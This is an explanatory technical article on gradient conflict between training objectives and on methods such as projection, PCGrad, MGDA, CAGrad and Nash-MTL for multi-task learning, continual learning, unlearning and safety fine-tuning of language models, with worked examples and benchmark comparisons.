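# Gradient Conflict Between Training Objectives as a Guide to Safe Selective Updates

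## What does it mean for two training objectives to conflict?

Two training objectives for a neural network conflict when a small change to the network that improves it at one makes it worse at the other. This is called gradient conflict. Researchers look for it when a network learns several tasks together, when it learns new tasks after old ones, when they want it to lose some piece of knowledge, and when they adapt a language model to new work without spoiling its safe behaviour. They test for it by checking the sign of the dot product of the two objectives' gradients, which takes little extra computation because training largely computes these gradients anyway. If the sign is negative, a method can make a selective update, which is a training step that changes only some of the network's parameters or moves them only in some directions.

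### From a loss to a step

The parameters of a network, or weights, are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large language model has billions of them, and θ denotes the whole list. A loss is a function that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, so lower is better. The gradient of the loss, g, is a vector whose entries are the slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly applies the update θ ← θ − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the step. According to *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, all the standard deep-learning optimisers share this operation. Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset takes too much compute, so in practice training estimates it from small batches of examples.

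Now suppose the step goes along some other vector d, perhaps because d came from a different loss. What happens to L? Close to θ a smooth loss looks like a tilted plane. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the loss by g·Δ, the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up), plus a remainder that shrinks faster than Δ does. Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, gives the general form. Putting −ηd in place of Δ yields the first-order rule:

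L(θ − ηd) ≈ L(θ) − η g·d

To first order, the step lowers the loss if g·d is positive, raises it if g·d is negative, and leaves it unchanged if g·d is zero. Ordinary gradient descent works because it sets d equal to g, which lowers the loss by η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The vector d is the step the optimiser actually takes, which can differ from g. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient before stepping.

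Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used the rule to identify which training examples had helped or hurt a given prediction. They also tested the rule on a handwritten-digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. They had lowered the learning rate for these runs, which makes the approximation more accurate, and the network was tiny by present standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, states the rule in the same form.

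### Conflict

Two losses, L₁ and L₂, with gradients g₁ and g₂, conflict when g₁·g₂ is negative. To first order, a small gradient descent step on either loss then raises the other.

Many papers instead report the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposed) through 0 (orthogonal, or at right angles) to 1 (aligned). *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines conflict as a negative cosine, which is equivalent to a negative inner product because the two always have the same sign. However, the cosine doesn't show how much harm a conflict does, because it leaves out the gradients' lengths. When the cosine is negative, a step down g₁ raises L₂ by about η‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ times the cosine's absolute value, so the same cosine can accompany a large increase or a trivial one.

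Whether two losses conflict depends on the current parameters, so a conflict can appear or disappear during training. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives a one-dimensional example in which the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the other loss is θ². At θ = −20 the slopes are −60 and −40, so increasing θ reduces both losses, and the cosine between the gradients is 1. At θ = 5 the slopes are −10 and 10, and the cosine is −1. The losses conflict only when θ is between their minima, 0 and 10.

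### A worked example, and projection

A two-parameter example is enough to show what a method can do about a conflict. Let the gradients of the two objectives be g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. Their lengths are 4 and √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is about −0.71.

An obvious approach is to add the gradients and step against their sum, (3, 1). The sum's inner product with g₁ is 12 and with g₂ is −2, so the step lowers L₁ by 12η and raises L₂ by 2η. The total loss still falls by 10η. Yu and colleagues note that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own", since averaging them still lowers the combined loss. But a negative inner product between the two gradients means that the combined step may lower one loss while raising the other.

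If L₂ must not pay, the standard remedy is projection, which removes from an update its component along a chosen direction. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, give the one-sided formula. Let g be the gradient of the new objective and g_ref the gradient of the objective to be protected, which comes from a set of reference data. When g·g_ref is negative, replace g by

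g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / g_ref·g_ref) g_ref

and otherwise leave g alone. The result has an inner product of zero with g_ref. Among all the vectors that do not conflict with g_ref, it is also the one closest to the original g, so the formula makes the smallest correction that will do.

In the example, projecting g₁ off g₂ gives (4, 0) − (−4/2)(−1, 1) = (2, 2). A step along (2, 2) leaves L₂ unchanged to first order and lowers L₁ by 8η. The method can then add g₂ back to make progress on both objectives.

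| Direction d | Change in L₁ | Change in L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ alone: (4, 0) | −16η | +4η |
| Sum: (3, 1) | −12η | +2η |
| g₁ projected off g₂: (2, 2) | −8η | 0 |
| Projected g₁ plus g₂: (1, 3) | −4η | −2η |

Projection protects the other objective, but it keeps only a fraction 1 − cos² of the progress that g₁ would have made on its own loss, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In this example the squared cosine is one half, so half the progress is lost. At a cosine of −0.1, only one percent would be lost.

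The projected vector (2, 2) is also g₁ + 2g₂, the gradient of L₁ + 2L₂. So a projected step is an ordinary gradient step on a weighted sum of the losses, with the weight recomputed from the current gradients at each step. Scalarization, the simpler alternative, uses one fixed weight throughout training.

### Where the two objectives come from

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller dataset to adapt it to some use. Low-rank adaptation, the technique of *LoRA* (2021), requires fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer. The gradients in a conflict test then have entries only for those matrices. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the technique cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of as much as 10,000. Refusal training teaches a model to answer acceptable requests in full and turn down harmful ones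 outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes it as the traditional method for ChatGPT's models. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to training that scores the safety and helpfulness of the answer itself.

In multi-task learning, the two objectives are the losses of two tasks, and the aim is usually to make their sum low. In continual learning, the tasks arrive one after another, and *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) pairs the loss on the current task with the losses on a small store of examples from earlier ones. Unlearning pairs a loss that rewards forgetting on the forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, with an ordinary loss on the retain set, the data on which performance should be preserved. In safety fine-tuning, one loss comes from a customer's task and the other from a small collection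 of trusted safety examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 100 such examples. The gradient of the loss on the safety examples is called the safety gradient.

In unlearning, the sign that indicates conflict depends on how the forgetting objective is written. Forgetting means raising the model's ordinary loss on the forget set by gradient ascent. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the forgetting objective as the negative of that loss, so that it can be minimised. A negative inner product between its gradient and the retain gradient then means conflict, whereas with the ordinary forget-set loss a positive inner product would.

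The settings also differ in which objectives may be made worse. When two tasks matter equally, it can be reasonable to accept a small loss on one for a large gain on the other. For unlearning, Xiao and colleagues treat retention as the primary objective and allow forgetting only where it does not harm retention. Continual learning and safety fine-tuning usually protect one objective in the same way, which is why all three fields use the one-sided formula. By contrast, PCGrad, the multi-task method of Yu and colleagues, projects each gradient off the other.

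### Three ways to act on the signal

A method can change the direction of the step, freeze some of the parameters, or drop some of the training examples.

Yi and colleagues change the direction of the user's gradient by projecting it off the safety gradient whenever the two conflict. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports such conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps and projects only one of the two gradients, chosen at random each time, to avoid systematically favoring either objective. When the cosine between the main and auxiliary gradients is negative, Du and colleagues discard the auxiliary gradient for that step and follow the main one.

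Freezing relies on an inner product being a sum with one term per parameter. In the worked example the terms are −4 and 0, so the whole conflict comes from the first parameter. The sum can also be split into larger blocks of parameters. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, apply this to attention heads, the small units in a language model that carry information between positions in a text. Before safety training, they compute for each head the cosine between the safety gradient and a gradient for general ability. They combine this with a measure of how much the model's accuracy and refusals change when they switch that head off, because a head with strong conflict can still be redundant. They then train the quarter of heads with the lowest combined scores and freeze the rest. Freezing can also stop progress on an objective, as in the two-parameter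 example, where freezing the first parameter removes the conflict but stops all first-order progress on L₁.

Dropping examples relies on splitting the sum by example. The gradient of a dataset's loss is the average of its examples' gradients, so each example has its own inner product with the reference gradient g₂. Suppose g₁ = (4, 0) is the average over two examples with gradients (2, 3) and (6, −3), whose inner products with g₂ are 1 and −9. If the second example is dropped, a step using the gradient (2, 3) lowers L₁ by 8η, as much as the projected step did, and also lowers L₂ by η.

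*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient comparison to filter a real dataset. It scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public collection of fine-tuning data, and removed the 20 percent whose gradients aligned most closely with those of unsafe responses. The reference loss here falls as unsafe answers become more likely, so training on an example whose gradient aligns with the reference gradient pushes the model toward unsafe answers. Projection methods instead look for conflict, meaning updates that would harm the objective they are meant to protect.

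### What the inference takes for granted

A negative inner product predicts harm only if several conditions hold. The steps must be small enough for the linear approximation to hold. The gradients must be accurate even though they are estimated from batches. The reference data must represent everything the method is supposed to protect, and the loss on those data must capture the behaviour that people care about. For instance, a loss on refusals must be a good proxy for safety. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state two of these conditions when they introduce their test: the loss must be locally linear, and the stored examples must be representative of past tasks.

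Curvature is how fast a loss's gradient changes as the parameters move. It adds about ½η² dᵀHd to the change in loss that the first-order rule predicts, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A step orthogonal to a protected gradient can therefore still raise the protected loss.

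## How does multi-task learning change an update when gradients conflict?

In multi-task learning every task matters, so there is usually no single loss to protect. The default update adds the task gradients and steps against the sum. In the worked example, where g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), that step raises L₂. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several rules that combine the same gradients in other ways.

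With two tasks, each rule amounts to choosing a weight w for the second gradient. The step g₁ + wg₂ = (4 − w, w) lowers L₁ by (16 − 4w)η and L₂ by (2w − 4)η, so both losses fall if w is between 2 and 4. Plain addition uses w = 1, which is too small to lower L₂.

### Ignoring an auxiliary loss that disagrees

Du and colleagues care about only one of the two losses, and their rule drops the auxiliary gradient when it conflicts with the main one. If L₁ is the main loss, the rule sets w = 0 in the example. The rise in L₂ is acceptable because L₂ was included only to help reduce L₁. They also describe a graded version, which multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine between the two gradients when that cosine is positive. Most of their experiments use the on/off version, because small batches give a more reliable estimate of the cosine's sign than of its value.

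They prove that, with small enough steps, the rule still takes the main loss to a local minimum. The proof does not cover the speed of convergence, and the rule slowed it on one of their toy problems.

For a realistic test, Du and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise one ImageNet class, with a different class as the auxiliary task. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients was higher for similar pairs, such as trimaran and catamaran, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic light and rock python. On dissimilar pairs, ordinary joint training did worse than training on the main task alone. The gated version eventually recovered the single-task accuracy, but it didn't start blocking the auxiliary task until around step 15,000. They suspect that noisy cosine estimates contributed to the delay.

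### MGDA: the shortest average

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat the tasks as equals. Their goal is a Pareto optimal network, meaning one that no other setting of the parameters beats on some task without doing worse on another. They adapted the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri had published in 2012, to deep networks. At each step it looks for the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length:

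minimise ‖α₁g₁ + … + α_K g_K‖², with every α_i ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_K = 1

The case of two gradients shows why the shortest average is a good direction. The possible averages form the line segment between the tips of the two vectors, and the shortest one, d, ends at the point of the segment nearest the origin. Unless that point is an end of the segment, d meets the segment at a right angle. Its inner product with both g₁ and g₂ is then ‖d‖², so both losses fall by the same amount to first order. If d is zero, no direction lowers every loss to first order, and the network is at a Pareto stationary point.

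In the example α₁ is 3/13, which gives d ≈ (0.15, 0.77) and w ≈ 3.3. Both losses fall by 0.62η.

The weakness is that a short gradient pulls the average toward itself. If one task's gradient reaches zero, d is also zero, and training stops for all the tasks, however badly the others are doing. A milder form of the problem appears on NYUv2, a set of 1,449 indoor scenes with three tasks: labelling each pixel, estimating depth, and estimating which way each surface faces. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) reports that MGDA did best on surface direction but scored 30.5 on pixel labelling, compared with 38.3 for a network trained on that task alone.

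### PCGrad and the "tragic triad"

PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, starts from the projection formula and applies it to every task:

1. Compute the gradient of each task in the batch.
2. For task i, go through the other tasks in random order. Whenever the current version of g_i has a negative inner product with another task's original gradient g_j, project it off g_j.
3. Do the same for every task, and add up the results.

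With three or more tasks the order matters, because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

In the example, PCGrad projects g₁ off g₂ to get (2, 2), and g₂ off g₁ to get (0, 1). The step is their sum, (2, 3), which lowers L₁ by 8η and L₂ by η. This sum equals 1.25g₁ + 3g₂, so w = 3/1.25 = 2.4. In general, the weight on g₁ is 1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖² and the weight on g₂ is 1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖², so the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. If the gradients are equally long, the weights are equal, and PCGrad steps in the same direction as plain addition, but further.

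So conflict by itself doesn't change PCGrad's direction. Yu and colleagues blame slow progress on a combination they call the "tragic triad": conflicting gradients, a large difference in their lengths, and high curvature. In a narrow valley of one task's loss, for example, that task's gradient points steeply across the valley and dominates the sum. Because the slope changes quickly, the dominant task gains less from the step than the gradients imply, and the other task loses more. The optimiser then makes little progress along the valley floor.

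Two theorems support this, both for two tasks. The first assumes convex losses and a step size of at most 1/L, where L bounds the curvature of the total loss. PCGrad then converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the cosine is exactly −1. At such a point both projected gradients are zero, so PCGrad stops. For example, the one-dimensional losses (θ − 10)² and θ² conflict between 0 and 10. If PCGrad starts to the left of 0 and takes small steps, it stops just past θ = 0, where the total loss is about 100. The minimum total loss is only 50, at θ = 5. Yu and colleagues argue that gradients estimated from small batches will almost never be exactly opposed in a real network.

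The second theorem gives sufficient conditions for one PCGrad step to end at a total loss no higher than an ordinary step would reach:

- The cosine is at most −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²). Strong conflict satisfies this, and so does weaker conflict between gradients of very different lengths.
- The curvature along the ordinary step is at least ξL, where ξ = (1 − cos²)‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖².
- The step size is at least 2 divided by the amount by which that curvature exceeds ξL.

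The worked example meets the first condition, since −0.71 is below −0.63. It fails the second, because ξ is 1.3 and the curvature can't exceed its upper bound L. For small steps, PCGrad does worse on the total loss in this example, lowering it by 9η where plain addition lowers it by 10η. The third condition requires a step size of at least 2/L, while the convergence theorem allows at most 1/L, so the two theorems never cover the same step. PCGrad is therefore proven better only for steps so long that ordinary gradient descent may no longer lower the loss.

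PCGrad still did well in experiments. Yu and colleagues split CIFAR-100, an image dataset, into 20 tasks. A single network trained with PCGrad reached 71 percent accuracy, compared with 67.7 percent for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a specialised multi-task architecture raised its accuracy from 74.7 to 77.5 percent. On CelebA, which has 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, PCGrad had an average error of 8.69 percent, compared with 8.95 percent for Sener and Koltun's method. On NYUv2, PCGrad combined with an existing architecture had the best score on eight of nine measures.

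The largest gains came from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70 percent of the 50 in the larger one, while an ordinary shared controller failed to learn half the tasks in either set. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) later reported lower success rates for PCGrad, 72 percent on the smaller set and 50 percent on the larger. Separate controllers reached 90 and 74 percent.

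Yu and colleagues also looked for the triad directly during the first 100 iterations of training on two of the robot tasks. Curvature stayed positive and grew. The first condition of the second theorem held for most conflicting steps until the PCGrad run began to learn the harder task, and then held less often. That fits their account, but it is only one pair of tasks, and the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that the triad had held learning back.

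### Three refinements

Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, found that PCGrad had little to do in a translation model trained on many languages. Many pairs of languages had gradients with positive cosines, so the method rarely triggered. But a slightly positive cosine might still be poor for languages as close as French and Spanish. Gradient Vaccine therefore replaces PCGrad's implicit target of zero with a target for each pair of tasks, φ_T, which is a running average of their past cosines. When the current cosine φ falls below the target, it changes g₁ to

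g₁′ = g₁ + (‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖) (φ_T √(1 − φ²)/√(1 − φ_T²) − φ) g₂

which has a cosine of exactly φ_T with g₂. Setting φ_T to zero gives back PCGrad's projection. One consequence is that a pair of tasks that usually conflicts gets a negative target, so the method lets them go on conflicting about as much as usual.

In a test on translation from English into four languages, plain joint training averaged 22.48 BLEU (a score for overlap with reference translations), PCGrad 22.65 and Gradient Vaccine 23.89. Gradient Vaccine scored only 22.99 with a fixed target of 0.5 for every pair, so most of its gain over joint training depended on fitting the targets to the languages.

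Liu and colleagues had a different complaint. MGDA and PCGrad can come to rest at any Pareto stationary point, so where they end up depends on where they start. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) stays near the average gradient g₀ and looks for the best worst case there:

maximise the smallest g_i·d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

CAGrad's search for d reduces to finding one weight per task, so it doesn't have to run over every network parameter. At c = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows it approaches MGDA. When c is below 1, d has a positive inner product with g₀, and CAGrad provably converges to a stationary point of the average loss.

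With c = 0.5, CAGrad's step in the example is about (0.94, 1.06), which barely lowers L₂. With c = 0.4, the value Liu and colleagues chose for NYUv2, the step would still raise L₂ by 0.11η, so CAGrad limits the damage from conflict but doesn't always remove it.

Navon and colleagues borrowed from game theory. In Nash-MTL the tasks bargain over the step, and each task's payoff is its first-order gain, g_i·d. Among all steps up to a given length, the method takes the one with the largest product of payoffs. If G is the matrix whose columns are the gradients, the step is Gα, where the weights α solve

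GᵀGα = 1/α

with the reciprocal taken entry by entry. Each task's weight is thus the reciprocal of its own gain. Multiplying one loss by ten leaves the step unchanged, because that task's weight falls by the same factor.

With two tasks, the Nash-MTL update points along the sum of the two gradients, each divided by its length. This holds whether or not the gradients conflict, so the method corrects only for unequal lengths.

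### What each method gives up

The methods' steps differ in length, but this is mostly a matter of convention because the learning rate can compensate for it. The last two columns of the table remove this difference by dividing the fall in each loss by the fall that a step of the same length straight down that loss's own gradient would achieve.

| Method | w | Step d | Change in L₁ | Change in L₂ | Share for L₁ | Share for L₂ |
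|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | (3, 1) | −12η | +2η | 95% | −45% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 2.1 | (0.94, 1.06) | −3.76η | −0.12η | 66% | 6% |
| PCGrad | 2.4 | (2, 3) | −8η | −1η | 55% | 20% |
| Nash-MTL | 2.8 | (0.54, 1.31) | −2.16η | −0.77η | 38% | 38% |
| Gradient Vaccine, target 0.5 | 3.0 | (1.42, 4.15) | −5.69η | −2.73η | 32% | 44% |
| MGDA | 3.3 | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.62η | −0.62η | 20% | 55% |

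Every increase in w reduces progress on L₁ and increases progress on L₂. PCGrad still favours the task with the long gradient, MGDA favours the one with the short gradient by the same margin, and Nash-MTL falls midway between them. None of these is the correct answer, since they reflect different views of how progress should be divided between the tasks.

Navon and colleagues compared most of the methods on the same benchmarks. The figures for NYUv2 and QM9 (11 properties of molecules) measure how much worse the shared network was, on average, than separate networks, so lower is better. MT10 is the ten-task robot benchmark.

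| Method | NYUv2 | QM9 | MT10 success | MT10 seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.6% | 177.6% | 49% | 7.3 |
| Sum of log losses | 4.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| MGDA | 1.4% | 120.5% | – | – |
| PCGrad | 4.0% | 125.7% | 72% | 9.7 |
| CAGrad | 0.2% | 112.8% | 83% | 20.9 |
| Nash-MTL | −4.0% | 62.0% | 91% | 40.7 |

Nash-MTL has the best result in every column except running time. The most informative row may be the sum of log losses, a method that doesn't account for how the gradients interact. The logarithm only keeps losses with large scales from dominating. On QM9, this method still comfortably beat MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad, which suggests that most of the difficulty there came from unequal loss scales rather than gradient conflict. Even the best multi-task method did far worse on QM9 than separate networks.

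### Use in language-model training

Language-model developers have adopted several of these rules since 2025. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same gate as Du and colleagues. Its models, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, guess a label for a text, reason about the guess and then give a final answer. A supervised loss trains the guess, and reinforcement learning trains the rest. When the two gradients don't agree, the update uses only the reinforcement-learning gradient. On tweets labelled by emotion, one model reached 92.5 percent accuracy, against 91.4 with supervised training only and 82.5 with reinforcement learning only. These results compare whole training recipes, so they don't show how much the gate contributed.

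*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies CAGrad to training on human preferences. It gives each objective its own loss, computed directly from pairs of better and worse answers. It then centres CAGrad on a weighted gradient that the user specifies, and clips the correction to keep training stable. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) is closer to the one-sided projection of continual learning. It treats accuracy and completeness as the base objectives and restricts the gradient for user preferences to directions that interfere little with them, without requiring strict orthogonality.

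*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) lists MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad as the conventional methods and defines all three on the full model's gradient. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) instead applies PCGrad separately within each module, so it can resolve a conflict in one module while leaving the gradients in another unchanged.

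A cosine over the whole model can also miss disagreement on individual parameters. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, fine-tuned models on several phrasings of the same instructions and treated each phrasing as a task. The cosines were positive and fairly high, so PCGrad would have left the gradients unchanged. Yet for 57 percent of the parameters, at least two phrasings gave gradients with opposite signs, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' length. Sadrieh took a majority sign for each parameter and averaged only the gradients that matched it. On fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved the variation in each example's score across phrasings, with little loss of accuracy.

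The main drawback is memory use. Ordinary training can add each example's gradient to a running total, but these methods need a separate gradient for every task, and PCGrad also needs room for the projected copies. For a model with 8 billion parameters, three tasks and two bytes per number, the three original and three projected gradients occupy 96 gigabytes. However, large training runs already split such data across processors, and splitting it over eight leaves 12 gigabytes on each. The projections add little time, taking about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run in *Modular Gradient Surgery*.

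Whether training needs extra backward passes, the computations that produce gradients, depends on how the data are labeled. If every example has a label for every task, as in CelebA, each task needs its own pass through the shared layers. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, measured training times on CelebA. MGDA took 3.0 times as long as equal weighting, and Nash-MTL took 2.4 times as long. PCGrad took 9.8 times as long, but that figure covers five runs with different task weights, so a single run took about twice as long. If each example belongs to only one task, as when a batch mixes mathematics problems with chat, the trainer can split the batch by task, and the total computation hardly changes.

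Sener and Koltun reduce computation by taking gradients with respect to the network's shared internal representation, which requires only one backward pass, but Navon and colleagues found that this made Nash-MTL perform much worse. Recomputing the task weights only once every 100 steps worked better. It cut Nash-MTL's time on the robot benchmark from 40.7 to 7.9 seconds per episode, and success fell only from 91 to 87 percent. A fixed set of weights would require even less computation, and Sadrieh notes that large-scale studies have found it to work just as well once tuned.

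## Does gradient conflict predict harm between tasks, and does removing it help?

Methods such as PCGrad assume that gradient conflict predicts negative transfer and that removing conflict from the updates produces a better final model. Negative transfer occurs when a network trained on several tasks does worse on one of them than a network trained on that task alone. The first-order rule doesn't directly support either claim, because it covers only the effect of one small step on the training losses. The claims also need separate tests, because conflict could identify harmful pairs of tasks even if projection did nothing for them, and a projection method could help for reasons unrelated to conflict.

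### Weighted sums against specialised methods

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, argued that earlier comparisons had underestimated training on the plain sum of the losses. They compared it with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods, using the usual protections against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, for every method. They chose models on validation data, and on separate test data none of the five consistently beat the plain sum.

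On CelebA's 40 questions, training on the plain sum of the task losses gave 90.90 percent accuracy and PCGrad gave 90.93 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Drawing the task weights at random at every step gave 90.99 percent. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with only two tasks, it took 30 percent longer.

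The Meta-World result matters more because Yu and colleagues had reported their largest gains on those robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues stabilised training on the plain sum with standard techniques: a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large weights, and rewards rescaled to a similar range for every task. The plain sum then matched PCGrad on the ten-task set. On the 50-task set, PCGrad had a slightly higher average, but the difference was not significant. One run on the larger set took about 15 hours with the plain sum and nine days with PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues did not test Nash-MTL, the best performer in Navon and colleagues' comparison, and they acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in other settings.

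A specialised method might look better than an equal-weight sum only because it favours a different task. To account for this, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, traced the whole range of trade-offs that fixed weights can reach. For each pair of translation tasks, they trained 54 models, covering nine mixtures of the two tasks and six learning rates. They used a small network to make the tasks compete for capacity.

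For translation from English into French and Chinese, and into French and German, every specialised method gave results on the same curve as fixed weights. In most runs, the weights the methods computed at each step barely changed during training, so the methods were in effect using fixed weights too.

The result for French and Romanian was more surprising. The Romanian data had only 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. The two languages showed a clear trade-off on the training data but not on the test data, where a mixture of roughly 30 to 70 was best for both. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did noticeably worse.

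The two papers differ on how much the weights matter. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough on Cityscapes, where one loss is about ten times the size of the other. But Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs on that dataset gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. They also concede that tuning the weights by grid search becomes impractical with many tasks, and specialised methods at least avoid that search.

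Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, describe a search for task weights that takes less compute. They train 12 networks in parallel and every few epochs replace the weakest with copies of the strongest, slightly altering the copies' task weights. They tested the resulting task weights on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick line drawings. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same dataset in *ForkMerge*. The table gives average test accuracy. The two DomainNet rows come from different networks, so accuracies can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

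| Benchmark | Study | Fixed weights | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Kurin and colleagues | 90.90% | 90.93% |
| CelebA | Xin and colleagues | 90.77% | 90.65% |
| CelebA, questions in 8 groups | Royer and colleagues | 91.23% equal, 91.28% tuned | 91.18% |
| DomainNet | Royer and colleagues | 46.78% equal, 48.01% tuned | 42.78% |
| DomainNet | Jiang and colleagues | 63.0% equal | 63.3% |

DomainNet is the harder test for conflict removal because joint training hurts performance there. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, separate networks averaged 69.8 percent. Joint training scored 6.8 points lower, and PCGrad recovered only 0.3 of those points. Du and colleagues' gate averaged 62.3 percent and Nash-MTL 56.9. Royer and colleagues caution that such methods were not designed for collections of image styles.

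Tuning partly explains why earlier papers reported clearer gains. Published CelebA errors for PCGrad range from 8.69 to 10.01 percent, while PCGrad and the weighted sum differed by only 0.12 points in Xin and colleagues' tests. They also estimated that the choice of which three learning rates to try affects a score six to seven times as much as the random seed does. Kurin and colleagues add that several papers, including Yu and colleagues', reported validation scores. Those scores tend to overstate performance because researchers use the same data to select the model.

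### What the specialised methods may be doing instead

Some of the gains may be real but have little to do with conflict. Kurin and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without any protection against overfitting. The plain sum and most of the specialised methods quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict had not prevented the network from learning all 40 tasks. The plain sum overfitted sooner, but it matched the other methods when its training was stopped early. Kurin and colleagues concluded that the specialised methods act partly as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. MGDA and PCGrad can stop before the total loss reaches a minimum, and PCGrad's random ordering adds noise when there are three or more tasks.

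They tested this explanation on GradDrop, which randomly sets entries of the task gradients to zero so that the remaining entries tend to agree in sign. A version that ignored the signs performed almost identically on CelebA. This is stronger evidence against the conflict explanation than another tie with the plain sum would be, because the version that ignores signs removes only the method's use of conflict.

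### A trade-off that no weighted sum can reach

In theory, minimizing a weighted sum of losses can miss a balanced trade-off between tasks, whatever the weights. Suppose a network can reach only three pairs of losses on two tasks: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third pair is the balanced one, and neither of the others beats it on both tasks. With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the balanced pair.

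Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that gaps of this kind arise in two-layer linear networks when the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks. They analysed the two extreme cases, a single shared unit and one unit fewer than the number of tasks. With a single unit, and under some technical assumptions, weighted sums reach every Pareto optimal trade-off only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. If the tasks are random, the probability that such flips exist falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

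They illustrated the result by predicting three of the torques in a robotics dataset with a single shared unit. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the solutions clustered around networks that did well on only one or two of the three tasks. MGDA found a balanced solution that none of the weightings had reached.

The proof covers only linear networks with very little capacity, where every task has the same inputs. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss at once, and any choice of positive weights achieves this. Hu and colleagues argue that theory does not yet explain why weighted sums work so well in large nonlinear networks, and they say explicitly that they do not aim to refute Xin and colleagues' experiments.

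Their result also doesn't show that removing conflict helps. The three gradients still oppose one another at the balanced solution, because no step can improve one task without hurting another. MGDA did better there because it reached a different compromise.

### Does conflict predict negative transfer?

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction over a single step. They took a network partway through training on DomainNet, with either paintings or quick drawings as the target task and all the other styles as the auxiliary task. From the same starting parameters, they took one step on both tasks with various auxiliary weights, then compared the cosine between the two gradients with the change in validation performance. The cosine and the change were not strongly correlated, and performance sometimes fell more when the gradients agreed closely. The first-order rule should be most accurate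 over a single step, so the prediction probably fails because a change in training loss doesn't reliably predict performance on new images.

They then replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large weights and saw a similar pattern. The penalty often conflicts with the main loss because it pulls the parameters toward zero, while the main loss fits them more closely to the training data. The penalty can still improve performance on new data by limiting overfitting.

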